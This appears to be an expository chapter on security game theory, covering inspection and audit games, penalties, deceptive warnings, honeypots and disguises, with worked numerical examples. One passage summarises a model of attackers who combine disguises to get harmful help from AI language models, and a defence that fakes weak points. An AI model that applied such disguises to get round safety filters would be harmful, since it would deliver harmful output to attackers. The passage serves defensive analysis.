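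A numerical example shows how this works. A firm can spend 10 on pollution control, which satisfies the law, or 6, which half satisfies it, or nothing. An inspection costs the agency 1. Catching a firm that spent nothing is worth 4 to the agency, and catching one that spent 6 is worth 0.5. The fine for spending 6 is 10. Franckx's formulas then give the following results for different fines on spending nothing:

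| Fine for spending nothing | Inspection rate | What the firm does |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50% | spends 10 three times in four, otherwise nothing |
| 24 | 42% | the same |
| 30 | 30% | spends 6 six times in seven, otherwise nothing |

Raising the fine from 20 to 24 makes inspections less frequent but does not change the firm's behaviour, as Tsebelis predicted. Raising it to 30 does change the firm's behaviour, because inspections become so rare that half-compliance is cheaper than obeying the law. The firm less often spends nothing on compliance, but it never fully complies, and its average spending falls from 7.5 to about 5.1. A large increase in the fine can therefore change behaviour in ways the legislator did not intend.

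### What people do

Laboratory experiments are well suited to testing these predictions because the experimenter can change one payoff at a time. In *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?*, Rauhut (2015) reports that his 2009 experiment supported the claim that higher punishments lead to fewer inspections rather than fewer crimes. The 2015 experiment tested the companion prediction about rewarding inspectors. In the audit example, this prediction means that a bonus of 5 for each attack caught should halve the attack rate to 10% and leave the audit rate unchanged.

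Rauhut's 2015 experiment divided 200 people into "citizens", who could steal money from one another, and "inspectors", who could pay to detect thieves. Stronger incentives for inspectors reduced theft, as the theory predicts, but also led to more inspections, which the theory rules out. The inspectors responded to their own rewards as well as to what they expected the citizens to do, so people were less strategic than the model assumes. If offenders also respond to their own payoffs, a higher fine should deter some of them directly, even when neither side has committed to a strategy. The experiment cannot confirm this, because it varied the inspectors' incentives and not the punishment.

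Evidence from real crime is harder to interpret. Tsebelis cited a 1978 review for the US National Academy of Sciences by the criminologist Daniel Nagin, who found too little evidence to confirm that penalties deter. Tsebelis took this as indirect support for his theory, but the support is weak because, as he acknowledged, legislators tend to toughen penalties when crime rises, which could hide a real deterrent effect. The survey *Economics of Criminal Behaviour* reports that most studies find a deterrent effect from the probability of punishment and a smaller one from its severity. Becker had already noted that people with experience of the courts tend to think the same. This pattern counts against the strict claim that severity makes no difference, but it suggests that a defender shouldn't expect too much from a harsher penalty alone.

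### A heavier penalty in the guard's game

The game with one guard and two targets behaves partly like the inspection game. Suppose a new law raises the attacker's loss from being caught at A from 2 to 5. An attack on A is now worth 8 − 13*a*, where *a* is the probability that the guard is at A, and an attack on B is still worth −1 + 5*a*. The two values are equal at *a* = 0.5, so the guard divides the time evenly between the targets instead of spending 60% of it at A.

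If both sides choose at once, the attacker still strikes A with probability 2/7, because that probability depends only on the defender's losses. The defender's expected loss therefore stays at 2.86. If the defender commits first, the penalty at A frees the guard to spend half the time at B instead of 40%. The attacker goes to B, and the expected loss falls from 2.4 to 2.0.

| Penalty at A | Coverage of A | Attacker's expected payoff | Loss if both choose at once | Loss if the defender commits |
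|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60% | 2 | 2.86 | 2.40 |
| 5 | 50% | 1.5 | 2.86 | 2.00 |
| 14 | 33% | 0.67 | 2.86 | 1.33 |
| 40 | 17% to 20% | 0 (no attack) | 0 | 0 |

Once the penalty passes 32, one guard can give both attacks a negative expected payoff, so the attacker does not attack even in simultaneous play. This never happens in the audit example, however high the fine, because the defender would save money by dropping the audits once the attacks stopped. The guard costs the same at either target, so the defender gains nothing by changing the guarding probabilities that deter the attacker. Whether a very large penalty can replace commitment seems to depend on whether each use of protection costs the defender money.

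### Which payoff to change

Suppose the defender can change only one payoff at A, by one unit. Raising the penalty from 2 to 3 lowers a committed defender's loss from 2.4 to 2.25, while cutting the prize from 8 to 7 lowers it only to 2.29. The attacker suffers the penalty when the guard is there and collects the prize when the guard is not. At 60% coverage, raising the penalty by one unit therefore lowers the attack's expected value by 0.6, while cutting the prize by one unit lowers it by 0.4. A change in the penalty has more effect than an equal change in the prize when a target is well covered, and less when it is poorly covered.

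The advantage of raising the penalty over cutting the prize shrinks as the penalty grows, because the guard moves away from A and the penalty applies less often. Changing either payoff at A by three units lowers the loss to 2.0. With a four-unit change, cutting the prize gives a loss of 1.82, compared with 1.89 for raising the penalty.

Shi and colleagues proved a general version of this. At each target, the defender can shift spending between the attacker's reward and penalty, and coverage determines which change has more effect for the same amount spent. An optimal plan therefore never needs to change both payoffs at one target unless one of them has reached zero and can go no further.

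They also proved that the defender should make the target the attacker will actually strike more attractive and every other target less attractive. In the guard's game, raising the prize at B from 4 to 5 reduces the defender's loss to 2.25, as much as the extra penalty at A does, because the guard can spend more time at B without driving the attacker back to A. Adding one unit of penalty at both targets lowers the loss only to 2.35, because the penalty at B makes B less attractive.

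But making B more attractive is riskier than punishing attacks on A. It raises the attacker's expected payoff from 2 to about 2.4, while the extra penalty lowers it to about 1.8. An attacker with an alternative worth 2.2 would not have attacked in the original game, but would now attack B. The model assumes that an attack will happen, so a defender who isn't sure of this should probably prefer the penalty.

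How hard it is to find the best changes depends on what limits the defender. Shi and colleagues considered three kinds of budget.

With an additive budget, each unit of change uses a set amount of the budget, and the total must stay within a limit. For instance, a network administrator who moves valuable files off a server uses time and hardware for every change. This is the hardest case, because the defender chooses both the coverage and the payoffs, and the calculation multiplies them together. Standard methods for linear problems therefore don't apply, and a solver can get stuck at a plan that is better than similar plans but not the best overall. Shi and colleagues' method allows changes only in small fixed steps and discards whole groups of plans that cannot beat the best one found so far. It handled a few hundred targets in minutes. The problem is much easier if the budget is small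 and every unit of change uses the same amount of it, because some optimal plan then changes payoffs at no more than two targets.

Sometimes a higher authority instead sets a range for each payoff, as when a government fixes minimum and maximum fines for pollution and lets local agencies choose the exact amount. For each target the attacker might strike, the best plan makes that target as attractive, and every other target as unattractive, as the ranges allow. Once these payoffs are set, only the ordinary problem of placing guards remains.

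The last kind of budget limits how many targets the defender can change, but not by how much. For example, legislators might designate a few parts of a nature reserve as core zones, with far harsher punishment for anyone caught there. In the model, the defender makes these penalties unlimited, which effectively removes the zones from the game and frees all the rangers for other areas. Simple rules for choosing the zones, such as picking whichever zone helps most at each step, sometimes did much worse than the best choice.

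An unlimited penalty with no rangers is a mathematical convenience. If the guard stood at A on one day in a hundred, the penalty there would have to be 792 to remove the attacker's expected gain from an attack. Few attackers would weigh such a small chance of such a large penalty as carefully as the model assumes.

### When punishing people is costly

Becker's case for extreme fines is weaker if harsh punishment also hurts the defender. *Audit Games* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2013) studies a hospital that audits its staff for looking at patients' records without permission. The hospital commits to a probability of auditing each kind of access and to a single punishment level for anyone caught. Staff who work in fear are less productive, so the hospital loses in proportion to the punishment level even if it catches no one. A follow-up, *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources*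 (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2014), adds the cost of keeping spare employees to replace suspended ones.

The best punishment can be surprisingly hard to find. Suppose the defender in the guard's game can add the same extra penalty at A and B, at a cost of 0.3 per unit:

| Extra penalty at both targets | Expected damage | Cost of punishing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.40 | 0 | 2.40 |
| 1 | 2.35 | 0.30 | 2.65 |
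| 4 | 2.26 | 1.20 | 3.46 |
| 4.2 | 0 | 1.26 | 1.26 |

Each small increase in the penalty raises the defender's total losses, so a defender who tried them one at a time would give up. But an extra penalty of 4.2 is enough to deter both attacks, and it cuts the total to about half its starting value. The defender has to compare no extra penalty with a large one, because the amounts in between are worse than either.

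Blocki and colleagues make the same point about their own game. The results can improve, get worse and improve again as the punishment rises, so a search that moves only toward better results may miss the best punishment level. Trying every level in small steps works, but it can take too long when the cost of punishing is high and the answer must be precise. Their faster method, like ORIGAMI, relies on all the audited targets being equally tempting to the attacker. Sorting the targets by how tempting they are leaves only a short list of possible dividing lines between the audited targets and the rest. For each one, the problem reduces to an equation in one unknown.

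The 2014 paper extends this to several auditors who may each check only certain cases, such as managers who review only their own staff. It also allows a different punishment for each kind of violation. Varying the punishment seems to matter, since in the guard's game a penalty at A alone did more good than the same penalty at both targets.

Shi and colleagues chose a fixed budget over a running cost like the hospital's because a defender may change the payoffs once and then face many attacks, which makes it hard to divide the cost among them. The hospital's fearful atmosphere lasts as long as the policy does, so a running cost seems right there.

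### Making one outcome the only equilibrium

The redesigns described so far change the odds, but the defender still has to randomise. Han and colleagues wanted a game with a single equilibrium in which every player chooses one action with certainty. They also required the new payoffs to come from a fixed list, because wages and fines are usually round numbers and employee evaluations usually have only a few grades.

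In a zero-sum game, the designer can make any chosen outcome the only equilibrium as long as the list of allowed payoffs contains at least three different values. The first player chooses a row of a table, the opponent chooses a column, and the number where they meet is the first player's winnings. Neither player should want to switch, so the number at the chosen outcome must be larger than every other number in its column and smaller than every other number in its row. The designer can put a middle value at the chosen outcome, a low value in the rest of its column and a high value in the rest of its row.

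If the game does not have to be zero-sum, the designer needs only two payoff values to make the desired moves the equilibrium. The designer assigns each player the higher value for making the desired move and the lower value for any other move, whatever the other players do.

In Han and colleagues' small example from earlier, the designer wants the players to choose top left. The game fails the zero-sum condition in only one place. The 0 at top left is smaller than the 2 beside it, as it should be, but it should also be larger than the 0 below it. The designer can fix this with a bonus at top left or a penalty at bottom left. Han and colleagues rank the two equally because each changes one number by 1. A designer who had to fund the change would prefer the penalty, since they would have to pay the bonus in every round.

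A fixed list of values also makes the smallest redesign well defined. If any number were allowed, a bonus of 0.1 at top left would work, but so would 0.01 or 0.001, and there would be no smallest bonus. Han and colleagues' algorithm tries each permitted value at the chosen outcome and changes the other numbers in that row and column only as far as necessary. In their tests on random games with six moves for each player and ten permitted values, the chosen outcome was always the only equilibrium.

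Security designers can seldom use this method in full, because it assumes control over every payoff in the table. Staying home is the attacker's best move whatever the defender does only if attacking even an unguarded target is unprofitable. A penalty for getting caught can't make it unprofitable, because nobody is there to catch the attacker. Unless the defender can remove the prize, a single guard has to remain unpredictable.

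### Many people deciding at once

A welfare agency or a tax office faces thousands of people who each decide whether to cheat. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) studies an agency that pays people according to what they report about themselves. One example is the US Supplemental Security Income programme, which pays only people who report less than $2,000 in countable assets. The agency commits to a probability of auditing each possible report and penalises anyone it catches lying. If several equilibria are possible, the applicants choose the one that is worst for the agency. This is the opposite of the strong Stackelberg assumption, under which attackers break ties in the defender's favour.

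In their simplest example, half the applicants are entitled to a payment of 1 and half to a payment of 2. The penalty for falsely claiming the higher amount is 4, and each audit costs 1. If the agency audits a share *p* of the higher claims, an applicant entitled to 1 can expect 2 − 4*p* from lying and gets 1 by telling the truth, so lying pays if *p* is below a quarter. At exactly a quarter, these applicants are indifferent, so in the worst case they all lie and the agency's net benefit is 0.25 per applicant. Just above a quarter, they all tell the truth and the benefit jumps to almost 1.875. As in the guard's game with an unfriendly attacker, no rate is exactly the best, but the agency loses very little by auditing slightly above the threshold and a great deal by falling just short of it.

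Heavier penalties are useful here, as Becker suggested. Das and colleagues proved that heavier penalties never hurt the agency, because doubling the penalty lets it halve its audits without changing anyone's incentives. A higher fine also reduces audits in Tsebelis's game, but the defender there is no better off. Here the agency benefits from auditing less because it has committed to its audit rates.

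The proof assumes that harsher penalties are free and that an audit always reveals the truth. An agency that sometimes punishes honest people by mistake would have more reason to keep penalties moderate.

The agency could also wait for the reports before deciding where to audit, for example in response to suspiciously many claims for the higher amount. Das and colleagues found that this flexibility brings no advantage if there are so many applicants that no individual affects the totals and if penalties do not rise proportionally faster than payments. They give the example of Virginia's penalty for toll evasion, which is the unpaid toll plus a fee of up to $100, as one that meets the second condition.

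### Who can punish, and who can tamper

All these models assume that a caught attacker pays the penalty. In practice, the defender may stop an attack without learning who launched it, or may trace it to someone in a country that won't prosecute. Becker avoided this problem by defining his probability as the chance of conviction, which is lower than the chance of detection. In the audit example with a fine of 16, auditing slightly more than 20% of the time deters the attacker if every caught attacker pays. If only one in four pays, the defender has to audit more than half the time. If none of them pays, only constant auditing removes the profit from attacking.

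Raising the fine can make up for a low chance of punishment only while attackers have something left to lose. A fine of a million is no worse than a fine of a thousand for someone who owns a thousand, unless the law adds another punishment such as prison. Collecting a deposit solves this problem, but only if the attacker has to deal with the defender before attacking. Cutting the prize is often more practical against attackers the law cannot reach, because it doesn't require identifying them.

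Anyone who can change the payoffs can also make the defender worse off. Suppose the defender relies on the new penalty of 5 at A and guards each target half the time. A corrupt official then secretly restores the old penalty of 2 at A, and the attacker finds out. An attack on A is now worth 3 to the attacker and an attack on B 1.5, so the attacker chooses A and the defender loses 5 on average. Without the new penalty, the defender would have lost only 2.4.

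Han and colleagues warn that such tampering is harder to notice when the altered payoffs stay within their usual range. A fine of 2 looks normal if the courts often impose fines of 2. A defender who moves guards away from a target because of a penalty therefore has to keep checking that offenders there pay it.

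## Changing what the attacker knows

Attackers act on what they believe about a target, so a defender can sometimes redirect or prevent an attack by changing those beliefs, without hiring another guard or changing any real payoff. The defender can hide a fact, such as which of two buildings holds the more valuable goods, or plant a false one, for example by setting up a worthless computer that looks like an important server. The defender can also publish a rule for issuing warnings and keep to it, so that the attacker knows how far to trust each warning.

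The usual objection to relying on secrets is that they leak. The cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued in 1883 that a cipher should stay safe even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of open design applies the same idea to computers. Some ways of changing the attacker's beliefs fail badly once the attacker learns how they work, while others are designed for an attacker who knows the whole scheme.

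### Hiding facts

Suppose the attacker in the guard's game cannot tell building A from building B and cannot see the guard's schedule. The attacker has to choose a building at random, so the guard can stay at A all the time. Half of the attacks then fall on B, where the defender loses 4 per attack, so the average loss is 2, compared with 2.4 under the best published odds.

The guard's position can easily reveal the secret, though. An attacker who sees the guard outside the same building every day can guess that it is the valuable one and strike the other, and the defender then loses 4. *Exploring Information Asymmetry in Two-Stage Security Games* (Xu, Rabinovich and colleagues, 2015) mentions a common argument that extra defence can backfire by making the attacker suspect that a target is important. To keep the secret from an attacker who watches, the guard would have to spend equal time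 at both buildings, and the defender would lose 3.5 on average, which is worse than letting the attacker know everything. Hiding information is more promising when the protection is invisible, as with the hidden car trackers discussed later.

### Warnings that are sometimes false

Xu and colleagues themselves proposed revealing information. After long surveillance, an attacker may know how likely the guard is to be in each place, but only the defender knows where the guard is today. The defender can exploit this with a signalling scheme, a rule that sets which message the defender sends in each situation. The attacker knows the rule. The idea comes from Bayesian persuasion, the theory of how someone who can commit to such a rule can influence a listener who draws correct conclusions from every message. The economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow developed the theory.

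In Xu and colleagues' model, the attacker learns the odds that each target is guarded, picks one and goes there. On arrival, the attacker may get a warning that a guard is present, and then decides whether to attack. In the guard's game, the guard is still at A on 60% of days and at B on 40%.

Truthful warnings would not help the defender. If the defender warned at A only when the guard was there, an attacker who had chosen A would leave on those days and attack on the other 40% of days. The defender would still lose 4 on average, but the attacker would gain 3.2 instead of 2 because the guard would no longer catch anyone.

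So the defender has to issue some false warnings as well. At A, the best scheme is to warn whenever the guard is present and on 37.5% of the days when the guard is absent. Over 100 days, this gives:

| At A | Guard present | Guard absent |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | 60 days | 15 days |
| No warning | 0 days | 25 days |

If the attacker struck on all 75 days with a warning, it would lose 2 on 60 of them and gain 8 on the other 15, for a total of zero. A warned attacker is therefore indifferent and, under the usual assumption about ties, stays away. The attacker strikes only on the 25 days without a warning, so the defender's average loss at A falls from 4 to 2.5.

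At B, the defender gives a false warning on one in six days when the guard is absent. Over 100 days, the defender therefore gives 50 warnings, 40 of them true. The average loss at B falls from 2.4 to 2. Since both targets are still worth 2 to the attacker, the attacker chooses B, and the whole scheme reduces the defender's average loss by 0.4.

### Why a fully informed attacker obeys

The attacker knows that some warnings are false but can't tell which. Ignoring all of them gives an average payoff of 2, the same as before the scheme existed, and obeying all of them also gives 2, so the attacker loses nothing by staying away after a warning. The defender gains a lot, because an attack made after a warning is worth nothing on average to the attacker but sometimes does the defender great harm.

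The defender can also avoid relying on the attacker to break ties in its favour. Lowering the false-warning rate at B from one in six to 15% makes attacking after a warning lose money on average, and makes B slightly more attractive than A. The defender's loss is then 2.04.

Xu and colleagues proved that no signalling scheme can make the attacker worse off, since the attacker could always ignore the messages. They also proved that the best scheme leaves the attacker's payoff unchanged. Two messages are always enough at each target, because the defender can merge any messages that lead to the same response.

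These schemes do not help the defender in a zero-sum game. If the defender in the example gained 2 from catching an attacker at A and lost 8 from a successful attack, the average loss there would be 2 with or without the warnings. Against an attacker who would otherwise strike, the schemes help when a successful attack hurts the defender more than it benefits the attacker, or when capture hurts the attacker more than it benefits the defender.

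Xu and colleagues' air marshal example shows how much announcements can reduce the defender's expected loss. Suppose nine marshals protect 20 equally important flights. If the attacker targets a flight without a marshal, the attacker gains 1 and the defender loses 2. If the flight has a marshal, the attacker loses 1 and the defender gains 1. Each flight has a marshal 45% of the time, so the attacker gains 0.1 on average from an attack and the defender loses 0.65. If captains announce a marshal on every protected flight and on nine of the eleven others, the defender's expected loss falls to 0.2. With 99 marshals and 200 flights, it falls from 0.515 to 0.02.

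### How warnings can go wrong

Whenever the guard is away, the defender is tempted to give a warning. But if warnings appear every day, they carry no information and the loss at B returns to 2.4. As with the guard's odds, the defender has to keep a promise that is tempting to break. Here an observer can check part of the promise without learning where the guard was, because warnings at B should appear on half of all days.

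A much more serious problem arises if the attacker can see the warnings at both targets before choosing one. There is only one guard, so a missing warning at either target shows that the guard is at the other. If both targets carry warnings, the guard is at A only 40% of the time, and attacking A is worth 4 to the attacker. The attacker can therefore attack profitably every day, and the defender loses 6 on average, compared with 2.4 without warnings. Xu and colleagues assume that the attacker sees only the warning at the chosen target, and they leave the case where the attacker sees warnings at several targets as an open question. The scheme would suit on-screen messages shown after login better than signs on a fence, which an attacker could read before choosing a target.

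Mistakes about the attacker's payoffs are less dangerous. If an unguarded B is worth 5 to the attacker instead of 4, attacking despite a warning becomes profitable, so the attacker ignores the warnings. The defender then loses 2.4, which is no worse than having no scheme. Xu, Freeman and colleagues extended the method in 2016 to attackers with private information. The scheme must then give each type of attacker a reason to follow the message intended for that type.

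Chen, Hu and Jiang (2022), in *Strategic Signaling for Utility Control in Audit Games*, say that some medical centres and websites already use warnings to protect sensitive data. A person who requests a sensitive record may see a notice that someone could review the access. Chen and colleagues object that the usual models assume the defender knows too much about the attacker. They propose a strategy for repeated visits that limits the attacker's average payoff whatever the attacker does. The strategy still needs estimates of what the attacker gains from stealing data and loses from an audit, so it only partly solves this problem. They also point out that fewer notices would make the system more pleasant for ordinary users, which the guard's game does not take into account.

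### Decoys and honeypots

A defender sometimes wants an attack to happen. In Xu and colleagues' model, this can occur at targets where the defender gains more from catching an attacker than it loses from a successful attack. Suppose the defender gains 2 from a capture and loses 1 from a successful attack, while the attacker loses 1 if caught and gains 1 if successful. If the target is guarded 60% of the time, the attacker stays away and both sides get nothing. The defender can instead give an all-clear on every unguarded day and on two-thirds of the guarded ones. After an all-clear, the target is equally likely to be guarded or unguarded, so the attacker is willing to strike, and the defender gains an average of 0.4 across all days.

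A honeypot is a computer or service set up only to attract intruders. It can detect an attack, waste the attacker's time or reveal the attacker's methods. Durkota (2018) models honeypot placement as a game on an attack graph, a compact map of every sequence of steps that could compromise a network. The defender chooses where to put the honeypots, and the attacker then chooses a route through the graph.

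The guard's game shows why decoys can help even if the attacker never touches them. Suppose the defender builds copies of A that the attacker can't tell from the original, and anyone who enters a copy is caught and loses 2. The attacker knows how many copies there are and sees the guard's odds. The last column gives the defender's loss if the attacker can in fact recognise the copies.

| Copies of A | Guard's time at A | Attacker's expected payoff | Defender's loss | Loss if the attacker spots the copies |
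|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 2 | 2.40 | 2.40 |
| 1 | 40% | 1 | 1.60 | 6.00 |
| 2 | 28% | 0.4 | 1.12 | 7.20 |
| 3 | 20% | 0 | 0 | 8.00 |

The copies make a random attack on an A-like building less attractive, so the guard can spend more time at B. With three copies, the attacker has no reason to attack, though this result depends on a tie that a fourth copy would remove.

This scheme passes Kerckhoffs's test in one respect, because the defender can publish the number of copies and the guard's odds. Only which buildings are copies has to stay secret, much like a key. But a defender who relies on the copies moves the guard away from A, and loses heavily if the attacker can tell which building is real. Using one copy is better than using none only if the chance that the attacker can tell is below about 18%. With three copies, the limit is 30%.

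That chance may be high for real honeypots. Gonzalez (2019), a psychologist who studies cyber deception, calls their effectiveness questionable because they often stay in fixed places where attackers can easily find them. Small technical differences can also reveal a decoy. In *Decoys in Cybersecurity* (2021), people playing hackers on a network of 40 systems could compare a system's response time with the normal time for a working machine.

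Replacing decoys regularly would help, but it costs money. A trick may also lose its effect with use, so in *When to Deceive* (2025), Yang and Zhu treat the timing of deception as part of the defender's strategy. Timing also matters within a single break-in, because an intruder who meets one suspicious machine may begin to doubt the next. A defender who plans several deceptions has to consider how each one affects the intruder's beliefs about the rest.

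### Making machines look alike

Attackers usually scan a network to find out what software each machine runs before they attack. *Deceiving Cyber Adversaries* (Schlenker, Thakoor and colleagues, 2018) studies a network administrator who can falsify the answers to these scans. Each disguise uses part of a limited budget. Networks change rarely, so the administrator chooses one fixed set of disguises instead of randomising every day.

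Their small example has three machines, worth 10, 0 and 6 to an attacker, and the defender loses whatever the attacker gains. The defender can make the worthless machine look like either of the others, but cannot make the two valuable ones look alike. An attacker who can see through any disguise takes the machine worth 10. If the worthless machine looks like the first, an attacker who can't tell them apart gets 5 on average by picking one of the two at random. Taking the third machine is better, so the defender's loss falls from 10 to 6.

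However the defender disguises the machines, the loss against a fully informed attacker is at least their average value, which is about 5.3 here. Disguises create groups of machines that look alike, and at least one group must have an average value at or above the overall average. If the defender can make every machine look identical, the loss equals the overall average, which is the lowest possible.

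Schlenker and colleagues also considered a naive attacker, who doesn't know about the deception and always prefers machines with a certain appearance. Such an attacker might, for instance, rank machines using a public database of software flaws. Suppose this attacker prefers whatever looks like the third machine:

| Disguise of the worthless machine | Loss to the naive attacker | Loss to the informed attacker |
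|---|---|---|
| Looks like the first machine | 6 | 6 |
| Looks like the third machine | 3 | 10 |

The second plan exploits the naive attacker's preference, but it leaves the most valuable machine exposed to anyone who knows the plan. Schlenker and colleagues found the same pattern in simulated networks with random values. Plans for naive attackers generally did much worse against informed ones, and the cautious plans missed most of the possible gain against naive attackers. A defender who doesn't know which kind of attacker to expect can at least be sure that the cautious plan's loss won't rise if the attacker learns the plan.

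Finding the best disguises is computationally hard for large networks, although a quick method came within 3.4% of the best result in tests with 15 machines. The model's assumptions about payoffs may be a bigger limitation. In *General-Sum Cyber Deception Games under Partial Attacker Valuation Information*, Thakoor, Tambe and colleagues (2019) called it unrealistic to assume that the game is zero-sum and that the defender knows exactly what the attacker wants, and they developed a version without either assumption.

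### When some of the intruders are staff

Deception inside a company can also catch employees who mean no harm. *Duplicity Games for Deception Design with an Application to Insider Threat Mitigation* (Huang and Zhu, 2020) distinguishes adversarial insiders, who want to steal or sabotage, from selfish ones, who break rules for convenience or out of curiosity. In the incident database it uses, these groups accounted for 26% and 12% of cases. The other 62% involved carelessness, which the model leaves out because incentives have little effect on it. The company can't tell adversarial and selfish insiders apart, so it has to use the same deception on both.

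A duplicity game gives the defender three tools. A "generator" sets the features each machine shows, and can make a real server look like a honeypot or a honeypot look like a real server. A "modulator" changes real payoffs, for example by making login slower. A "manipulator" changes what people believe before they look at any machine, for example by misreporting the share of honeypots.

In Huang and Zhu's example, a selfish insider gains 1 from using a real server and loses 0.3 by entering a honeypot, and the company gains or loses the same amount. An adversarial insider gains 0.9 from a real server and loses 1 in a honeypot, and the company's payoffs are the opposite. Adversarial insiders therefore stop once honeypots make up about 47% of the machines, while selfish insiders continue until the share reaches about 77%.

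Suppose a company has 20 real servers and 80 honeypots. The staff use none of them, so the company is safe from theft but gets no work done. If the company openly identifies 61 of the honeypots, 19 stay hidden among the 20 real servers. Trying one of these 39 machines is then slightly unprofitable for an adversarial insider, who stays away, but worthwhile for a selfish one. The company therefore does better by revealing some of the honeypots than by revealing none.

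Averaged over all mixtures of insiders and honeypots, the best generator raised the company's payoff by 35.6%. Combining it with false reports about the share of honeypots raised the payoff by 59.3% on average. Both figures come from calculations with invented payoffs, and the second also depends on insiders believing the reports. The company does best when it has no honeypots but its staff believe there are many, and this would stop working as soon as someone found out.

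Huang and Zhu also proved that messages alone cannot improve the company's results if all the insiders' interests directly oppose its own. The best generator reveals nothing in that case, and reveals everything if their interests match the company's. The result for opposed interests agrees with Xu and colleagues' result for zero-sum games, and suggests signalling is most useful when some recipients share part of the defender's interest.

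### Misleading an attacker who searches for weak points

*A Theoretical Game of Attacks via Compositional Skills* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies deception to the defence of AI language models. The attacker wants a model's help with something harmful and disguises the purpose of the request. The defender tries to filter out such requests. Because the attacker can combine disguises, the number of combinations, *N*, grows very quickly.

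The defender has a fixed budget *c*, and one unit of it is enough to stop one harmful purpose under one combination. If *p* is the share of attacks that have the most common purpose, the attacker's success rate in equilibrium is

1 − *p* × *c*/*N*

As *N* grows, the success rate approaches 100%, because the defender has to spread the budget over every combination.

The defender can avoid this by creating false weak points. For example, the system might appear to accept a harmful request but return a harmless and useless answer. An attacker who mistakes this for success will keep using the same combination, so the defender needs to guard only one combination per purpose. When *c* is a whole number, the attacker's success rate becomes 1 minus the combined share of the *c* most common purposes, regardless of *N*. With four equally common purposes, 45 combinations and a budget of 2, the success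 rate falls from 98.9% to 50%.

Wu and colleagues proved that misleading the attacker never does worse than the ordinary defence. But the proof assumes that the attacker believes the false weak points and acts on nothing else, which is doubtful if the attacker checks whether the answers are useful. An attacker who saw through the trick could use an unguarded combination and succeed every time. The defender would lose little in this example, because the ordinary defence stopped only about 1% of attacks. With two combinations instead of 45, it would stop a quarter of them, so the defender could lose more.

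The model also assumes that learning to stop one combination gives no protection against similar ones. If some protection carried over, the ordinary defence would do better and deception would have a smaller advantage.

### Experiments with human attackers

The Tularosa study tested deception on professional red-teamers, people whom organisations hire to attack their systems as an exercise. According to *Informing Autonomous Deception Systems with Cyber Expert Performance Data* (2021), they spent two days attacking identical copies of a simulated network. The experiment had four conditions:

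| | Not told about deception | Told that there might be deception |
|---|---|---|
| No decoys | control group | warning only |
| Decoys | decoys only | decoys and warning |

Both the decoys and the warning affected the attackers' ability to make progress towards the real targets. Attackers who believed that deception was present were also more likely to report confusion, self-doubt and frustration, but this is harder to interpret because those who were already struggling may have been quicker to suspect deception. The comparison between conditions doesn't have this problem, because the experimenters decided who received the warning.

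Kerckhoffs's objection seems weaker given these results, because a defender can admit to using decoys and still slow attackers down. But disclosure may make the decoys less useful as traps. *A Descriptive Model for Modelling Attacker Decision-Making in Cyber-Deception* (2025) represents the Tularosa participants with scores for belief and scepticism. Participants who didn't know about the deception are assigned about 0.7 for belief and 0.4 for scepticism. Those who knew are assigned 0.6 for both and are less likely to engage with a decoy. The scores are assumptions chosen to fit each study, so the model offers an interpretation of the experiment, not a separate test. It does suggest that a company trying to delay intruders should mention its decoys, while one trying to catch them should probably keep quiet.

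Edward Cranford, Gonzalez and colleagues used an online game about insider attacks to test deceptive warnings like those in Xu and colleagues' model. People playing the attackers attacked far more often than the theory predicts for rational players. In the guard's game, ignored warnings at B could at worst raise the defender's loss from 2 back to 2.4, and the guard would catch four out of five people who ignored one. As a remedy, Gonzalez proposes adapting the defence to each attacker's behaviour instead of using one fixed scheme for everyone.

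## Removing attack options and raising the cost of attack

A defender can put a target out of reach or make attacks cost more than they return. Unlike decoys and deceptive warnings, which depend on what the attacker believes, these changes still work when the attacker fully understands them.

In the guard's game, walling off A lets the guard stay at B permanently, which deters the attacker and cuts the defender's average loss from 2.4 to zero.

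Closing A also gives up whatever A was useful for. If A is a shop that earns 3 a day, the defender loses more by closing it than it lost to the attacks. Closing B would deter the attacker just as well, because the defender could then guard A permanently, and attacking a guarded A is worth −2 to the attacker. The defender should therefore close whichever target is less useful, which may not be the one attackers want most. The attacker in this example has no targets besides A and B, but in practice there may be easier ones elsewhere.

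### When attacks cost too much

Suppose instead that both targets stay open but every attack costs the attacker an amount *k*, in tools or working time, whether or not the guard is there. At the defender's best odds, both attacks were worth 2. The cost lowers both to 2 − *k*, so the attacker stays away once *k* exceeds 2. A smaller cost doesn't help the defender, because it reduces the value of both attacks equally and the attacker still strikes B.

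Changing how often the guard stands at A can't lower this threshold. If the guard stands at A with probability *a*, deterring an attack on A requires *a* ≥ (8 − *k*)/10, and deterring an attack on B requires *a* ≤ (1 + *k*)/5. Both can hold only if *k* is at least 2.

A cost that applies only at A, such as a better lock, works differently:

| Cost of an attack | Defender's loss if the cost applies at both targets | Defender's loss if it applies only at A |
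|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.40 | 2.40 |
| 0.5 | 2.40 | 2.27 |
| 1 | 2.40 | 2.13 |
| 2.5 | 0 | 1.73 |
| 6.5 | 0 | 0 |

The lock on A helps from the start, because it makes A less attractive and lets the guard spend more time at B. Adding one unit of cost at A also reduces the defender's loss more than raising the penalty by one unit (which gives a loss of 2.25) or shrinking the prize by one unit (2.29), since the attacker incurs the cost on every attempt. A lock that adds one unit of cost at B alone would backfire, raising the defender's loss to 2.67, because the guard would have to spend more time at A to stop the attacker from switching.

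A design that relies on the threshold can fail suddenly. If *k* is 2.5, any probability of guarding A between 55% and 70% deters every attack. Suppose a new tool then cuts *k* to 0.5. If the defender guards A with probability 60%, the attacker gains 1.5 on average by striking B, and the defender loses 2.4, the same as if attacks had no cost. A defender who chose 55% does worse, because the attacker now prefers A and the average loss is 4.5.

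The defender also gets no warning that *k* is close to the threshold. The attacker never attacks when *k* is 2.1 and always attacks when it is 1.9, so a long period without attacks shows that *k* is above the threshold but not how far above.

### Removing attacks from software

Software designers can often remove an attack and keep most of what made the target useful. Under least privilege, a photo viewer with no permission to use the network can't send a user's files anywhere, even if an intruder controls it. Isolation puts programs in separate compartments, so an intruder who takes over one program still has to break out of its compartment to reach the others. Isolation also raises *k*, because an attack that needs two flaws costs roughly as much as finding both.

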